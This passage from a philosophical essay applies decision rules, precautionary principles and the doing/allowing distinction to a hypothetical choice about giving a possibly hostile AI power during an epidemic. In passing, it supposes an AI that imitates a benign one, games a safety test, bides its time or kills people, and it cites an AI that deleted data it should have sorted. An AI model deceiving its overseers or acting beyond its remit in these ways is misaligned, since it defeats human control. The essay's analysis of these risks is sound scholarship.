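Because the epidemic table counts deaths, the group finds the highest expected toll for each option and chooses the option with the lowest of these. Suppose the advisers agree that the chance of hostility is between 0.1 and 30 per cent. Limited use and full power both have their highest expected tolls at 30 per cent, 14.6 million deaths for limited use and 300.7 million for full power. Refusal results in 20 million deaths whatever the probability, so the group chooses limited use. It would refuse if the top of the range were above 54.5 per cent, and would hand over full power only if the whole range were below 0.72 per cent.

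The bottom of the range makes no difference here, so a group whose range is 0.1 to 30 per cent makes the same decision as it would if its range were 29 to 30 per cent. If the range is a single figure, the rule is the same as ordinary expected-harm reasoning, and if it is 0 to 100 per cent, the rule is the same as maximin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, who proposed the rule, also proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were following it. Most of the conditions are standard, but two are distinctive. One of these is certainty-independence, which means that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which of them is better. The standard theory has a stronger requirement, that the ranking stay the same when the two options are mixed with any third option.

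Under uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either, because mixing can be a hedge. In the urn with an undisclosed mix of red and black balls, someone may not care which colour she bets on but dislike both bets. If she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, her chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains, so she may well prefer the coin toss.

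The proof derives the set of probabilities from a person's choices, so the seven cannot use it to decide what their range should be. They would have to base the range on evidence and advice, and the result can depend heavily on whom they listen to. If one adviser insists on 60 per cent while everyone else stays below 30, the group must either refuse the AI's help or reject her estimate as unreasonable.

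Ellsberg had earlier proposed a milder rule, drawing on work by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. For each option, the person works out the expected result at her best guess of the probability and the worst expected result over the range she finds reasonable. She then averages the two, giving the first a weight equal to her confidence in the guess. Suppose the group's best guess is a 0.5 per cent chance of hostility, and its range is still 0.1 to 30 per cent. At the best guess, full power leads to about 2 million fewer expected deaths than limited use, but at the top of the range it leads to 286 million more. Because the possible loss is so much larger than the gain, the group should choose limited use unless its confidence in the guess is above about 99.3 per cent.

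### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg's two urns showed that people prefer known odds to unknown ones. His second experiment, with a single urn, tests one of Savage's axioms directly. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
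| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. The first preference suggests that they think red is more probable than black, and the second that they think black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow. Removing yellow from both sides of the second comparison leaves black more probable than red, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

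The rules that don't use probabilities don't explain the choices either. All four bets have a worst case of $0 and a best case of $100, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank them equally. The largest regret is also the same for both bets in each pair. Maxmin expected utility does explain the choices. If the urn could hold anything from 0 to 60 black balls, the lowest expected winnings are $33.33 for I and $0 for II, and $33.33 for III and $66.67 for IV, so the rule favors I over II and IV over III.

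The preference for known odds had limits. Many people would still bet on red from the known urn in the first experiment when it held 49 red balls and 51 black ones, but Ellsberg thought they would switch once the known odds were bad enough. Letting people draw a few balls from the unknown urn first made them less reluctant to bet on it, but they still showed the same pattern. If people reason about an AI in the same way, a few reassuring tests would reduce their unease without removing it.

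### Are such choices rational?

The usual choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. In the urn, yellow pays nothing under both I and II, and $100 under both III and IV. Without the yellow column, the second choice is identical to the first, so anyone who prefers I should prefer III.

Savage's reasoning starts with a person who would not prefer IV to III if she knew the ball was not yellow. If she knew it was yellow, she would not prefer IV either, since both bets would pay the same. Since she would not prefer IV in either case, it is hard to see why she should prefer it when she doesn't know whether the ball is yellow.

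A person who makes the usual choices can reply that yellow matters because it is combined with black. Together they make up exactly 60 of the 90 balls, so bet IV has a known two-thirds chance of winning, although neither colour's chance is known separately. Someone who cares how well founded her odds are therefore has a reason to look at the whole bet. The two sides disagree about whether she should care about that.

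Ellsberg imagines a defender of Savage who accuses such a person of counting the worst possibilities twice. The defender says her best estimate already includes them, weighted by how likely she thinks they are, so she should use it. She replies that she would rely on it if they were betting pennies, but with high stakes she also wants to know how much she might reasonably expect to lose. Her reply is more persuasive when the estimate is a rough compromise between conflicting advisers than when it sums up plenty of good evidence. The seven's estimate is much closer to a rough compromise.

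A more serious objection concerns choices made over time. A person who prefers IV to III may learn that the ball is not yellow. She must now choose between red and black, and she prefers red, which reverses her plan. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) that every way of handling this reversal has unreasonable results. If she fails to foresee it, she can end up with an option that is worse than another whatever happens. If she foresees it, she may turn down free information to avoid being tempted to switch. If she commits to the plan that looked best at the start, her choice between red and black can depend on money she has already spent and cannot recover.

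The same thing can happen to the seven. Suppose their range is 0.1 to 30 per cent, so that maxmin expected utility favours limited use, with at most 14.6 million expected deaths. Someone then offers a free test that sounds an alarm half the time, but nobody knows whether the alarm has anything to do with hostility. If it sounds, the chance of hostility could be as high as 60 per cent, because a hostile AI might always set it off. The worst expected toll of limited use rises to 21.2 million, above the 20 million from refusing, so the group refuses. If the test stays silent, the chance could also be as high as 60 per cent, because a hostile AI might always keep it silent, and the group again refuses. Judged by the group's original range, running the test has raised the worst expected toll from 14.6 to 20 million, whatever the result.

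This cannot happen to a group with a single probability. The probabilities it would assign to the AI being hostile after an alarm and after silence must average out to the one it started with, so they cannot both be higher. Here the two figures of 60 per cent come from incompatible assumptions about the test, and the group guards against each in turn.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein count a choice as rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analysed. They compare the urn choices to judging an event less likely than a special case of it, a mistake that typically embarrasses people when someone explains it. They expect people to be embarrassed by the urn choices too, once they see what follows from those choices over time.

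The economist Siniscalchi replies in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that these results come from ordinary trade-offs. A person might want to respond to ambiguity however she likes, to judge each decision only by what can still happen, and always to carry out the plan that looked best at the start, but she cannot fully have all three. If she turns down information, she may still value it but value keeping to her plan more. Siniscalchi accepts the test of whether people would stand by their choices after reflection, but says that the answer is up to the people choosing and that he is not ashamed of such choices.

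He does show that someone who dislikes ambiguity can be clear-headed about it. But this branch of decision theory treats that dislike as a matter of taste, like a dislike of risk, so his argument helps the seven less than it helps a gambler. A gambler can decline information as a matter of taste, but it is much harder for a group to justify letting 20 million people die because it disliked vague odds, or because it avoided a free test whose result might have upset its plans.

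Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people choose as they do in the urn experiments out of a habit of being wary of bets with unknown odds. In ordinary life the habit is sensible, because the person offering the bet may have rigged it. They consider this wariness a mistake in experiments where nobody can change the odds, but rational when an opponent can manipulate them. An AI might be such an opponent, so the seven would have good reason for caution even if these critics are right about the urn.

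### What each rule commits a group to

The seven could agree on every figure in the table, and on a range for the chance of hostility, and still disagree about what to do. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed in a similar way about how people should choose principles of justice if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls favoured maximin, and Harsanyi favoured maximising expected utility. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) argues that they disagreed because they held different moral ideals, not because either had made a technical mistake in decision theory. Rawls was modelling autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, whereas Harsanyi was modelling an impersonal concern for everyone's total welfare. The rules in the epidemic case also seem to reflect different views of what is morally important.

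Expected-harm reasoning aims to minimize the expected number of deaths, counting everyone equally. Harsanyi's approach provides one argument for it. If you were equally likely to be any of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the option with the fewest expected deaths would give you the lowest chance of dying. A group that adopts this rule has to publicly defend a particular probability, or at least a claim about which side of a threshold it falls on. The group must also be willing to risk a billion lives if the chance of losing them is small enough.

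Under maximin, the group chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Refusal guarantees that no more than 20 million people will die, and that guarantee has some value for a group that has no right to gamble with other people's lives. But however unlikely the group thinks hostility is, it must be willing to let 12 million people die whom limited use of a benign AI would have saved.

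Minimax regret compares options by the complaints people could make once the truth about the AI came out. If the group refuses a benign AI, 19 million people die who could have lived, and under this rule their complaint counts as much as that of people killed by a hostile AI. A group that uses the rule therefore agrees to be judged by knowledge it did not have when it chose. The rule also gives whoever lists the options some power over the result.

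Maxmin expected utility suits a group that has to answer to people with very different views of AI, because it aims for a decision the group can defend under any reasonable estimate of the danger. But the group has to say in advance which estimates count as reasonable, or the most alarmed adviser's estimate will determine the decision. It should also settle how it will respond to new evidence before it collects any, because the free test changed its plans.

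None of these rules takes account of who causes the deaths. In the shut-down case, which has no middle option, a group should switch the AI off under maximin, minimax regret or equal probabilities. The same is true under expected-harm reasoning if the probability is above the 1.9 per cent threshold, and under maxmin expected utility if the top of the probability range is above it. A group that adopts any of these rules must be prepared to kill 20 million people by switching the AI off. The rules give different results in the epidemic case mainly because limited use is an option there.

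A group might avoid that conclusion by changing its range. Ellsberg observed that a rule giving extra weight to the worst reasonable estimate tends to favour familiar arrangements, because people feel surer of their odds. People who had lived safely with the AI for ten years might put the chance of hostility between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The worst expected toll of leaving it on would then be about 11 million, and they would leave it on, although they might have refused to give the same AI power initially. Ellsberg warned that such confidence may be self-deceptive, since it can rest on overlooking "some treacherous possibilities". In this case, one such possibility is that the AI is only biding its time.

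## Precaution when both options can end in disaster

People who want to refuse the AI's help often describe refusal as the cautious choice. In law and public policy, this kind of reasoning is usually called the precautionary principle, a family of principles that call for protective measures against grave threats before anyone has proved the threats real. It grew partly out of regret over past regulation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the cause, as with asbestos and lung disease, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. A regulator considering a new pesticide can usually avoid that mistake by rejecting it. The seven people in the epidemic case can't avoid disaster by refusing the AI's help, because 20 million people die if they refuse.

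### Weak and strong versions

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced a stronger version at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Their statement calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

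The Rio version rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delaying precautions, but it doesn't require anyone to take them. In the epidemic case, it would stop someone from arguing that safeguards can wait because nobody has proved the AI hostile. But Turner and Hartzell point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that a person who takes no precautions still complies if she gives some reason other than uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), thinks weak versions state a truism, though a useful one. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

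Other versions of the precautionary principle have different requirements. Sunstein reports a classification by Richard Stewart that includes a requirement to use the best available technology and an outright prohibition. Each applies unless supporters of the activity can show that it poses no appreciable risk. The seven could use the AI under the technology requirement, behind the best safeguards anyone knew how to build, but the prohibition would require them to refuse until somebody showed that the AI was safe. That might never happen if a hostile AI can imitate a benign one.

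### Why the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein mainly criticizes a principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including inaction, carries some such risk, so applying the principle consistently would rule them all out.

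He gives many examples. A government that demands long testing of new medicines protects people from unsafe drugs but keeps effective ones from patients who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water could make public supplies so expensive that people dig private wells, which may contain more arsenic. In each case, the precaution either prevents a benefit that would have saved lives or creates a substitute risk.

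The epidemic case is an extreme example, since at least a million people die under every option. If the seven must avoid every option that threatens human health, they cannot choose any of them.

Sunstein attributes the precautionary principle's appeal partly to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than equal gains are liked, and partly to a mistaken belief that nature is benign. Both could affect the seven. Deaths caused by an AI would feel like a loss they had brought about, whereas deaths from a virus might seem natural. Someone who considers only the AI will find the principle easy to apply, but only because she has ignored the epidemic.

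The Wingspread burden of proof has a related problem, because the side that gets to describe the choice can put the burden on the other. In the epidemic case, the burden seems to fall on those who want to give the AI power. In the shut-down case, where the AI already runs everything, one could argue that its supporters must prove that running it is safe. But one could equally treat switching it off as the activity that needs proof, and those who propose this cannot prove it harmless because it kills 20 million people.

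### Possible catastrophes on both sides

The philosopher Neil Manson had made a similar objection in 2002, which Turner and Hartzell summarise. He divides every precautionary principle into a damage condition (how bad the harm must be), a knowledge condition (how well people must understand its cause) and a remedy. What he calls the "catastrophe principle" combines catastrophic harm with the weakest possible knowledge condition, so people must take the remedy if, for all anyone knows, the activity might cause the catastrophe.

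Manson compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. A standard reply is that many gods are possible, including one who rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe to protect themselves. The risk of being punished for belief offsets the risk Pascal describes. Similarly, for all anyone knows, a precaution against one catastrophe might cause another.

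Maximin is open to the same problem. Suppose the seven are choosing only between refusing and handing over full power, and maximin has led them to refuse. One of them then imagines that the epidemic could mutate and kill 1,500 million people if they refuse, while handing over power would still kill at most 1,000 million. Others add other possibilities. The table gives the worst cases in millions of deaths, assuming a world population of 8,000 million.

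| Possibilities on the list | Refuse | Hand over full power | Choice under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original two columns | 20 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| The epidemic might also mutate | 1,500 | 1,000 | Hand over |
| A hostile AI might also kill everyone | 1,500 | 8,000 | Refuse |
| The mutated epidemic might also kill everyone | 8,000 | 8,000 | Tie |

Each addition to the list has changed the result, even though the group has learned nothing about viruses or AI between the first row and the last. Hans Jonas, an early advocate of precaution, wrote that people should pay more attention to "the prophecy of doom" than to the prophecy of bliss. His advice does not help here because both options can now end in disaster.

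Expected-harm reasoning handles the mutation much better. If the mutation has a one-in-a-million chance, it adds 1,480 to the expected deaths from refusing. The break-even probability of hostility, about 1.9 per cent, then rises by less than two ten-thousandths of a percentage point. If virologists instead put the chance at one in ten, the expected deaths from refusing are 168 million and the break-even probability is about 16.7 per cent. The mutation therefore matters in proportion to its likelihood, as it should. But this reasoning relies on probabilities, and the seven turned to precaution because they did not trust theirs.

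A compromise is to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical Foundations for Worst-Case Arguments* (2023) argues that the better of two reasons for attending to bad outcomes is risk-avoidance, which means paying more attention to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are known. In a crude version, the seven might count the chance of any catastrophe as ten times its estimated value. The break-even probability for a hostile AI would then fall to about 0.19 per cent, but a one-in-a-million mutation would still make almost no difference. This avoids the reversal, but only if the group is willing to make at least rough estimates.

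### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend maximin by limiting when it applies. His *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) draws on conditions that Rawls suggested. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may use maximin when they have no reliable probabilities, when they care relatively little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and when the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

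Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would sensibly take the second, because an extra $50 isn't worth the possibility of being shot. He thinks buying insurance fits the same pattern, and that one can reasonably argue climate change does too, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

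The seven probably lack reliable probabilities, and a billion deaths is certainly unacceptable. But Gardiner's principle applies only if they care little about the gains they may give up by refusing, and nobody could reasonably care little about the 19 million lives that a benign AI with full power would have saved. The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, and here it is 20 million deaths. The principle therefore does not support refusing. Nor does it support choosing limited use over full power, since 7 million more people could die under limited use if the AI is benign.

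The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Jonathan Aldred's reading of the condition, in which some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. A billion deaths might be such an outcome, especially if the survivors could not rebuild. But 20 million deaths hardly seem a mere loss of potential gains. If both outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh, the group can't use Aldred's reading to decide which to avoid.

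Critics object that the principle is trivial when the condition about gains does hold. If the epidemic caused only mild fevers, the seven could refuse a possibly hostile AI without much thought. They need guidance because accepting the AI could lead to enormous harm and so would refusing it, and Gardiner's conditions are hardest to meet in such cases.

### How realistic a threat must be

Gardiner's demand for realistic threats is a more promising answer to the reversal, since it would exclude idle speculation. But the group needs a test of what counts as realistic. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. If almost any suspicion is enough, every option carries a possible catastrophe, but if the group demands strong evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain threats people wanted it for.

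David Resnik's version, also in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls for reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". He judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent. On his view, a threat can be plausible without being even minimally probable. A group can therefore use his test without knowing probabilities, but a well-constructed story about a deadly mutation could qualify even if the mutation was almost impossible.

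The threshold matters a great deal. Suppose the group again uses maximin to choose between refusing the AI and giving it full power, and that a hostile AI and a mutated epidemic may each meet the threshold or fall short of it.

| Threats that pass the test | Worst case if the group refuses | Worst case with full power | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI only | 20 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Mutation only | 1,500 | 1 | Hand over |
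| Both | 1,500 | 1,000 | Hand over |
| Neither | 20 | 1 | Hand over |

Refusal is the cautious choice only if the group takes the hostile AI seriously and dismisses the mutation. It may have good grounds for dismissing the mutation. For instance, virologists might know that any change making this virus so deadly would also stop it spreading. But the group could also dismiss it unfairly, by demanding laboratory evidence of the mutation while accepting a thought experiment about the AI. Supporters of the AI could apply the opposite double standard, dismissing a hostile AI because no AI has ever killed a billion people, even though no epidemic has killed 1.5 billion people either.

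The seven should therefore agree on the standard a threat must meet before they list the threats. They might require a mechanism in which every step has some precedent, even if the whole sequence has none. Applying one standard to both sides prevents the group from deciding the outcome by choosing which side has to meet the harder test, though the standard itself may still be wrong.

### Consistency and efficiency

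The philosopher Daniel Steel builds a response to Sunstein's objection into the principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes one of Steel's formulations, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it could lead to a catastrophe through a "scientifically plausible mechanism". Steel also requires proportionality, which a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Efficiency means that it must favour less costly precautions over more costly ones.

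The consistency and efficiency requirements both help in the epidemic case. Suppose the principle rules out any option that could lead to more than 10 million deaths. All three options could, so this version rules out its own precautions and is inconsistent. If the limit is 100 million instead, it rules out only full power. The group can then avoid the catastrophe by refusing to use the AI or by using it in a limited way. Limited use is more efficient because it gives up fewer of the lives a benign AI could save.

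However, the group can choose from a wide range of limits and still be consistent. Any limit from 30 million up to just under 1,000 million gives the result above. A limit of 25 million also rules out limited use, under which a hostile AI could kill 30 million, and leaves only refusal. The seven would still need a reason to call 30 million deaths a catastrophe but not 20 million, or to put both below the limit. Someone who already favored one option could easily pick the limit that produced it.

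### What the group gives up

Sunstein's later paper *Maximin* (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows that it may make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities, but sees a difficulty where removing a danger also imposes very high costs or gives up very large gains. This suggests replacing Gardiner's requirement of caring little about the gains with a test of how much the safer option would improve the worst case and how much the group might lose by choosing it. The table applies the test to each pair of options, in millions of lives.

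| Choice | Lives saved if the AI is hostile | Lives lost if the AI is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse instead of handing over full power | 980 | 19 |
| Limited use instead of full power | 970 | 7 |
| Refuse instead of limited use | 10 | 12 |

The test supports avoiding full power, since the possible saving is far larger than the possible loss. It does not clearly favor refusing over limited use. This seems more sensible than following maximin and refusing outright.

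The comparison still depends on probabilities, though less obviously. The safer option leads to fewer expected deaths only if the chance of hostility is above the break-even probability, which is 1.9 per cent for the first row and 54.5 per cent for the last. Someone who says that 980 million clearly outweighs 19 million assumes that hostility is not extremely unlikely. That assumption may well be right, and it is easier to defend than a precise estimate. But the seven should state it openly, because it is the point a supporter of the AI would dispute.

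### The charge of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. He calls outcomes "fatal" if they are bad enough to require precaution, and he assumes that people can judge likelihoods only roughly. In the minimal version of the principle that Boyer-Kassem examines, if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes and neither likelihood is negligible, people should prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to lead to one.

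Peterson combines this with three other requirements. People must rank all their options consistently. They must not prefer an act to another that does at least as well whatever happens. Under his Archimedean condition, if a worse nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible fall in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for it. He proves that these requirements and the minimal principle cannot all hold, and concludes that the precautionary principle should not be used to choose between actions.

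Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects its premises. He argues that the Archimedean condition begs the question, because the precautionary principle rests on the idea that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for some catastrophes. He also says that Peterson's framework requires a full list of outcomes, whereas many advocates think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list. He cites the unforeseen damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer.

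His remaining objection is that Peterson's minimal principle depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines two plans for a team repairing a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the team dies under plan X if any of five devices explodes, each with an 8 per cent chance, and that no two can explode together. Under plan Y, the team dies only if one other event occurs, which has a 15 per cent chance. The total chance of death is 40 per cent under X and 15 per cent under Y, so Y is obviously the cautious choice. But Peterson's principle favours X, because 8 per cent is less than 15 per cent. If someone describes the five explosions as a single event, the principle favours Y instead.

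This last objection is the most convincing, since advocates of precaution have no reason to accept a principle that depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Boyer-Kassem acknowledges that he has shown only that Peterson's argument fails, and he offers the coherence of precaution as a conjecture. Even a complete defence would not help the seven much. Peterson's minimal principle compares only equally bad fatal outcomes, so it gives no guidance when one option leads to 20 million certain deaths and another to a possible billion. The claim that ordinary benefits cannot outweigh a catastrophe does not help either, because the benefit of accepting the AI's help is preventing another catastrophe.

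### Maximin and AI regulation

The law professor Matthew Tokson uses similar reasoning to argue for actual AI regulation. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) responds to the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who think the danger of extinction is too hard to quantify to justify restrictions. Tokson answers that governments already act on threats they can only estimate, including climate change and pandemics. He argues that they may follow maximin when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, but the state's governor vetoed it later in the month the article appeared.

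To show that the threat is realistic, he cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. He also breaks the danger into stages with precedents. AI systems already surpass people at some narrow tasks. Some have pursued unintended aims, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it all. Humans have driven less capable species extinct. He suggests estimating the probability of each stage and multiplying the results.

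These precedents are useful evidence that the threat deserves attention, but they are hard to reconcile with maximin. If the estimates are good enough for calculating expected deaths, they give policymakers a rough probability, which maximin leaves out. In the epidemic case, limited use has the fewest expected deaths at a 10 per cent chance of hostility, but refusal is the maximin choice. The experts' estimates are therefore a better reason to restrict the AI's power than to do without it.

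The usual reply to Tokson's argument is that regulation can mean forgoing benefits. Sunstein warns that a new technology may offer "miracles", extraordinary gains whose probability is low or unknown, and that these may mirror the worst cases. An AI that could cure most diseases would be one example. If the people who die without those cures count as victims of regulation, as Bostrom's surgery argument implies, strict regulation also has a catastrophic worst case. Tokson reasonably concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms, but weighing benefits against harms means abandoning maximin.

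His case is stronger for some kinds of regulation than for others. If basic safety requirements delay useful systems only slightly, the public loses little, and Gardiner's condition about gains is nearly met. Under a permanent ban, the public would lose any cures that only advanced AI could provide. Supporters of a ban would have to show that the danger justified that loss, and they couldn't do so by pointing to the worst case alone.

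### Options that avoid both disasters

Precaution can still help the seven if they stop equating it with refusal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes more of the Wingspread statement than most critics do, and the longer text calls for an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". *There Is No Core to Precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation together capture them better than his single principle.

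Turner and Hartzell distinguish several things people call precautions: abstaining from a risky activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage, and preparing to repair it afterwards. Refusing the AI is abstention, but the group could also separate the laboratories from the supply networks so that a hostile AI could not use them together. If this cut the worst toll from giving the AI full power from 1,000 million to 500 million without making a benign AI less effective, the break-even probability would double to about 3.8 per cent. Waiting for more information can also be a precaution, though people may die in the meantime.

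The most valuable measures would protect people whichever threat turned out to be real. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke recommend "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if they fail in their main aim. For the seven, one such measure might be vaccine factories that the AI cannot control. These could slow the original epidemic, respond to a mutation and help survivors if a hostile AI released a new disease. They would require money and skilled staff, but the group could build them without first deciding which catastrophe was more likely.

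Limited use could serve a similar purpose, but its worst case of 30 million deaths assumes the virus does not mutate. If the AI could keep a mutated epidemic below 100 million deaths with limited access, limited use would have a far better worst case than either refusing or handing over full power. If it could not, limited use would protect people from the AI but leave them exposed to the mutated virus. The seven therefore need to ask what the AI could do against a deadlier virus with only limited access.

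A group may find that no option avoids both disasters. In the shut-down case, the group can only leave the AI on or switch it off, and either choice could reasonably count as cautious.

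## Causing harm and allowing harm under uncertainty

Under the decision rules discussed so far, it makes no difference who causes the deaths. Many moral philosophers think it does matter, because causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. This view is called the doctrine of doing and allowing.

### Why causing harm might be worse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A driver is taking five people to hospital for anti-venom and will arrive in time only if she drives over a healthy person who is blocking the road. It seems wrong for her to kill him. In a second version, he is lying beside the road with a snakebite, and the five will die if she stops to treat him. Most people would say she may drive on. One person dies and five are saved in both versions, but the driver causes his death in the first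 and only allows it in the second.

Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to the sequence or failing to stop it. Foot thought this mattered because rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to be helped. Warren Quinn added that if others were permitted to kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than she would lose, her body would belong to the community and not to her. Fiona Woollard developed this idea, arguing that people's bodies and belongings are truly theirs only if others may neither damage them nor demand their use.

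Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, reject the doctrine. Peter Singer compares people who could cheaply save strangers from famine but don't with a passer-by who lets a child drown. Shelly Kagan argues that no account of the distinction both fits our judgements about particular cases and explains why it should matter. James Rachels challenges the distinction with a pair of cases in which few people think the second man behaves any better than the first. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there.

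Quinn replied that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally wicked. This seems right, and it makes the bathtub case a poor guide to the epidemic case, because Smith and Jones had no justification, while the seven can cite millions of lives in support of either choice.

### Thresholds of risk

Some philosophers hold that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences. The seven do not know whether giving the AI power would kill anyone, so an absolute prohibition needs a rule for acts that might kill. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers three such rules. The first forbids any act that has a chance of killing, which rules out almost everything people do, and the second forbids only acts that are certain to kill, so it hardly ever applies. The third sets a threshold for the probability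 of killing, above which no benefit can justify the act and below which large enough benefits can.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, showed that probability thresholds give odd results when somebody combines several risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out their example. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. The theory permits killing a skier who means to kill, but absolutely forbids killing one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose it allows a shot if the chance that the skier is unaware is below 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being unaware. Each shot is then permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is unaware is 1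 − 0.92², or 15.4 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden.

Judging each shot separately would allow both. But if the marksman could hit both skiers with a single bullet, that would be one act with a 15.4 per cent risk. It is hard to believe that he may shoot them with two bullets but not with one.

The seven could run into the same problem. Suppose they will accept no more than a 1 per cent chance of causing mass deaths, and they are considering three AIs for three regions, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being hostile. Each installation is allowed when judged on its own, but installing all three is forbidden because the combined risk is about 1.5 per cent.

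Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed applying the threshold to each possible victim separately. Each skier faces only an 8 per cent chance of being wrongly shot, so both shots are permissible. Huemer objects that this rule permits exposing any number of people to risks just under the threshold, even if someone is then bound to suffer, but forbids exposing one person to a risk just over it. This objection is serious in the epidemic case, where a hostile AI with full power kills about one person in eight. At a 5 per cent chance of hostility, each person has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being killed by the AI. A threshold of 1 per cent per person would not rule out handing over power until the chance of hostility reached 8 per cent.

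An absolutist might instead forbid only intended killing, as in some versions of the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is merely foreseen. The seven don't intend anybody's death, so they would need no threshold, but the rule also wouldn't limit how large a risk they could take.

### Weights in place of thresholds

Someone who gives up absolute prohibitions can count a death caused more heavily than a death allowed. A theory that permits killing one person only to save a thousand or more, for example, in effect treats a killing as a thousand times as bad as a failure to save. The group multiplies each weighted harm by its probability and adds up the results. Two shots at 8 per cent then carry exactly twice the weighted harm of one and save twice as many people, so if either shot is justified, both are.

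Even an absolute prohibition can fit this scheme if the value of saving lives has a ceiling. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of people is worth at most 100 points and killing an innocent person costs 1,000. No rescue could then justify a certain killing, but a large enough rescue could justify up to a 10 per cent risk of one. The ceiling is a problem when millions of lives are at stake. Each extra life counts for less as the total approaches the ceiling, so saving 19 million people might count for barely more than saving 12 million.

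In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar defends a more general method for deontologists, who think that an act can be wrong even when it has the best outcome. He argues that they can rank reasons by strength and count each in proportion to the probability that it applies. In his ranking, duties not to harm weigh more than duties to help, and each person has a special reason to avoid causing harm herself. He objects that probability thresholds, like the principle of insufficient reason, give different results depending on how outcomes are divided. A firefighter who could ignore any outcome less likely than 1 per cent might split a change of wind into many slightly different winds and ignore them all. His *In Dubious Battle* (2018) also argues against thresholds for killing in war.

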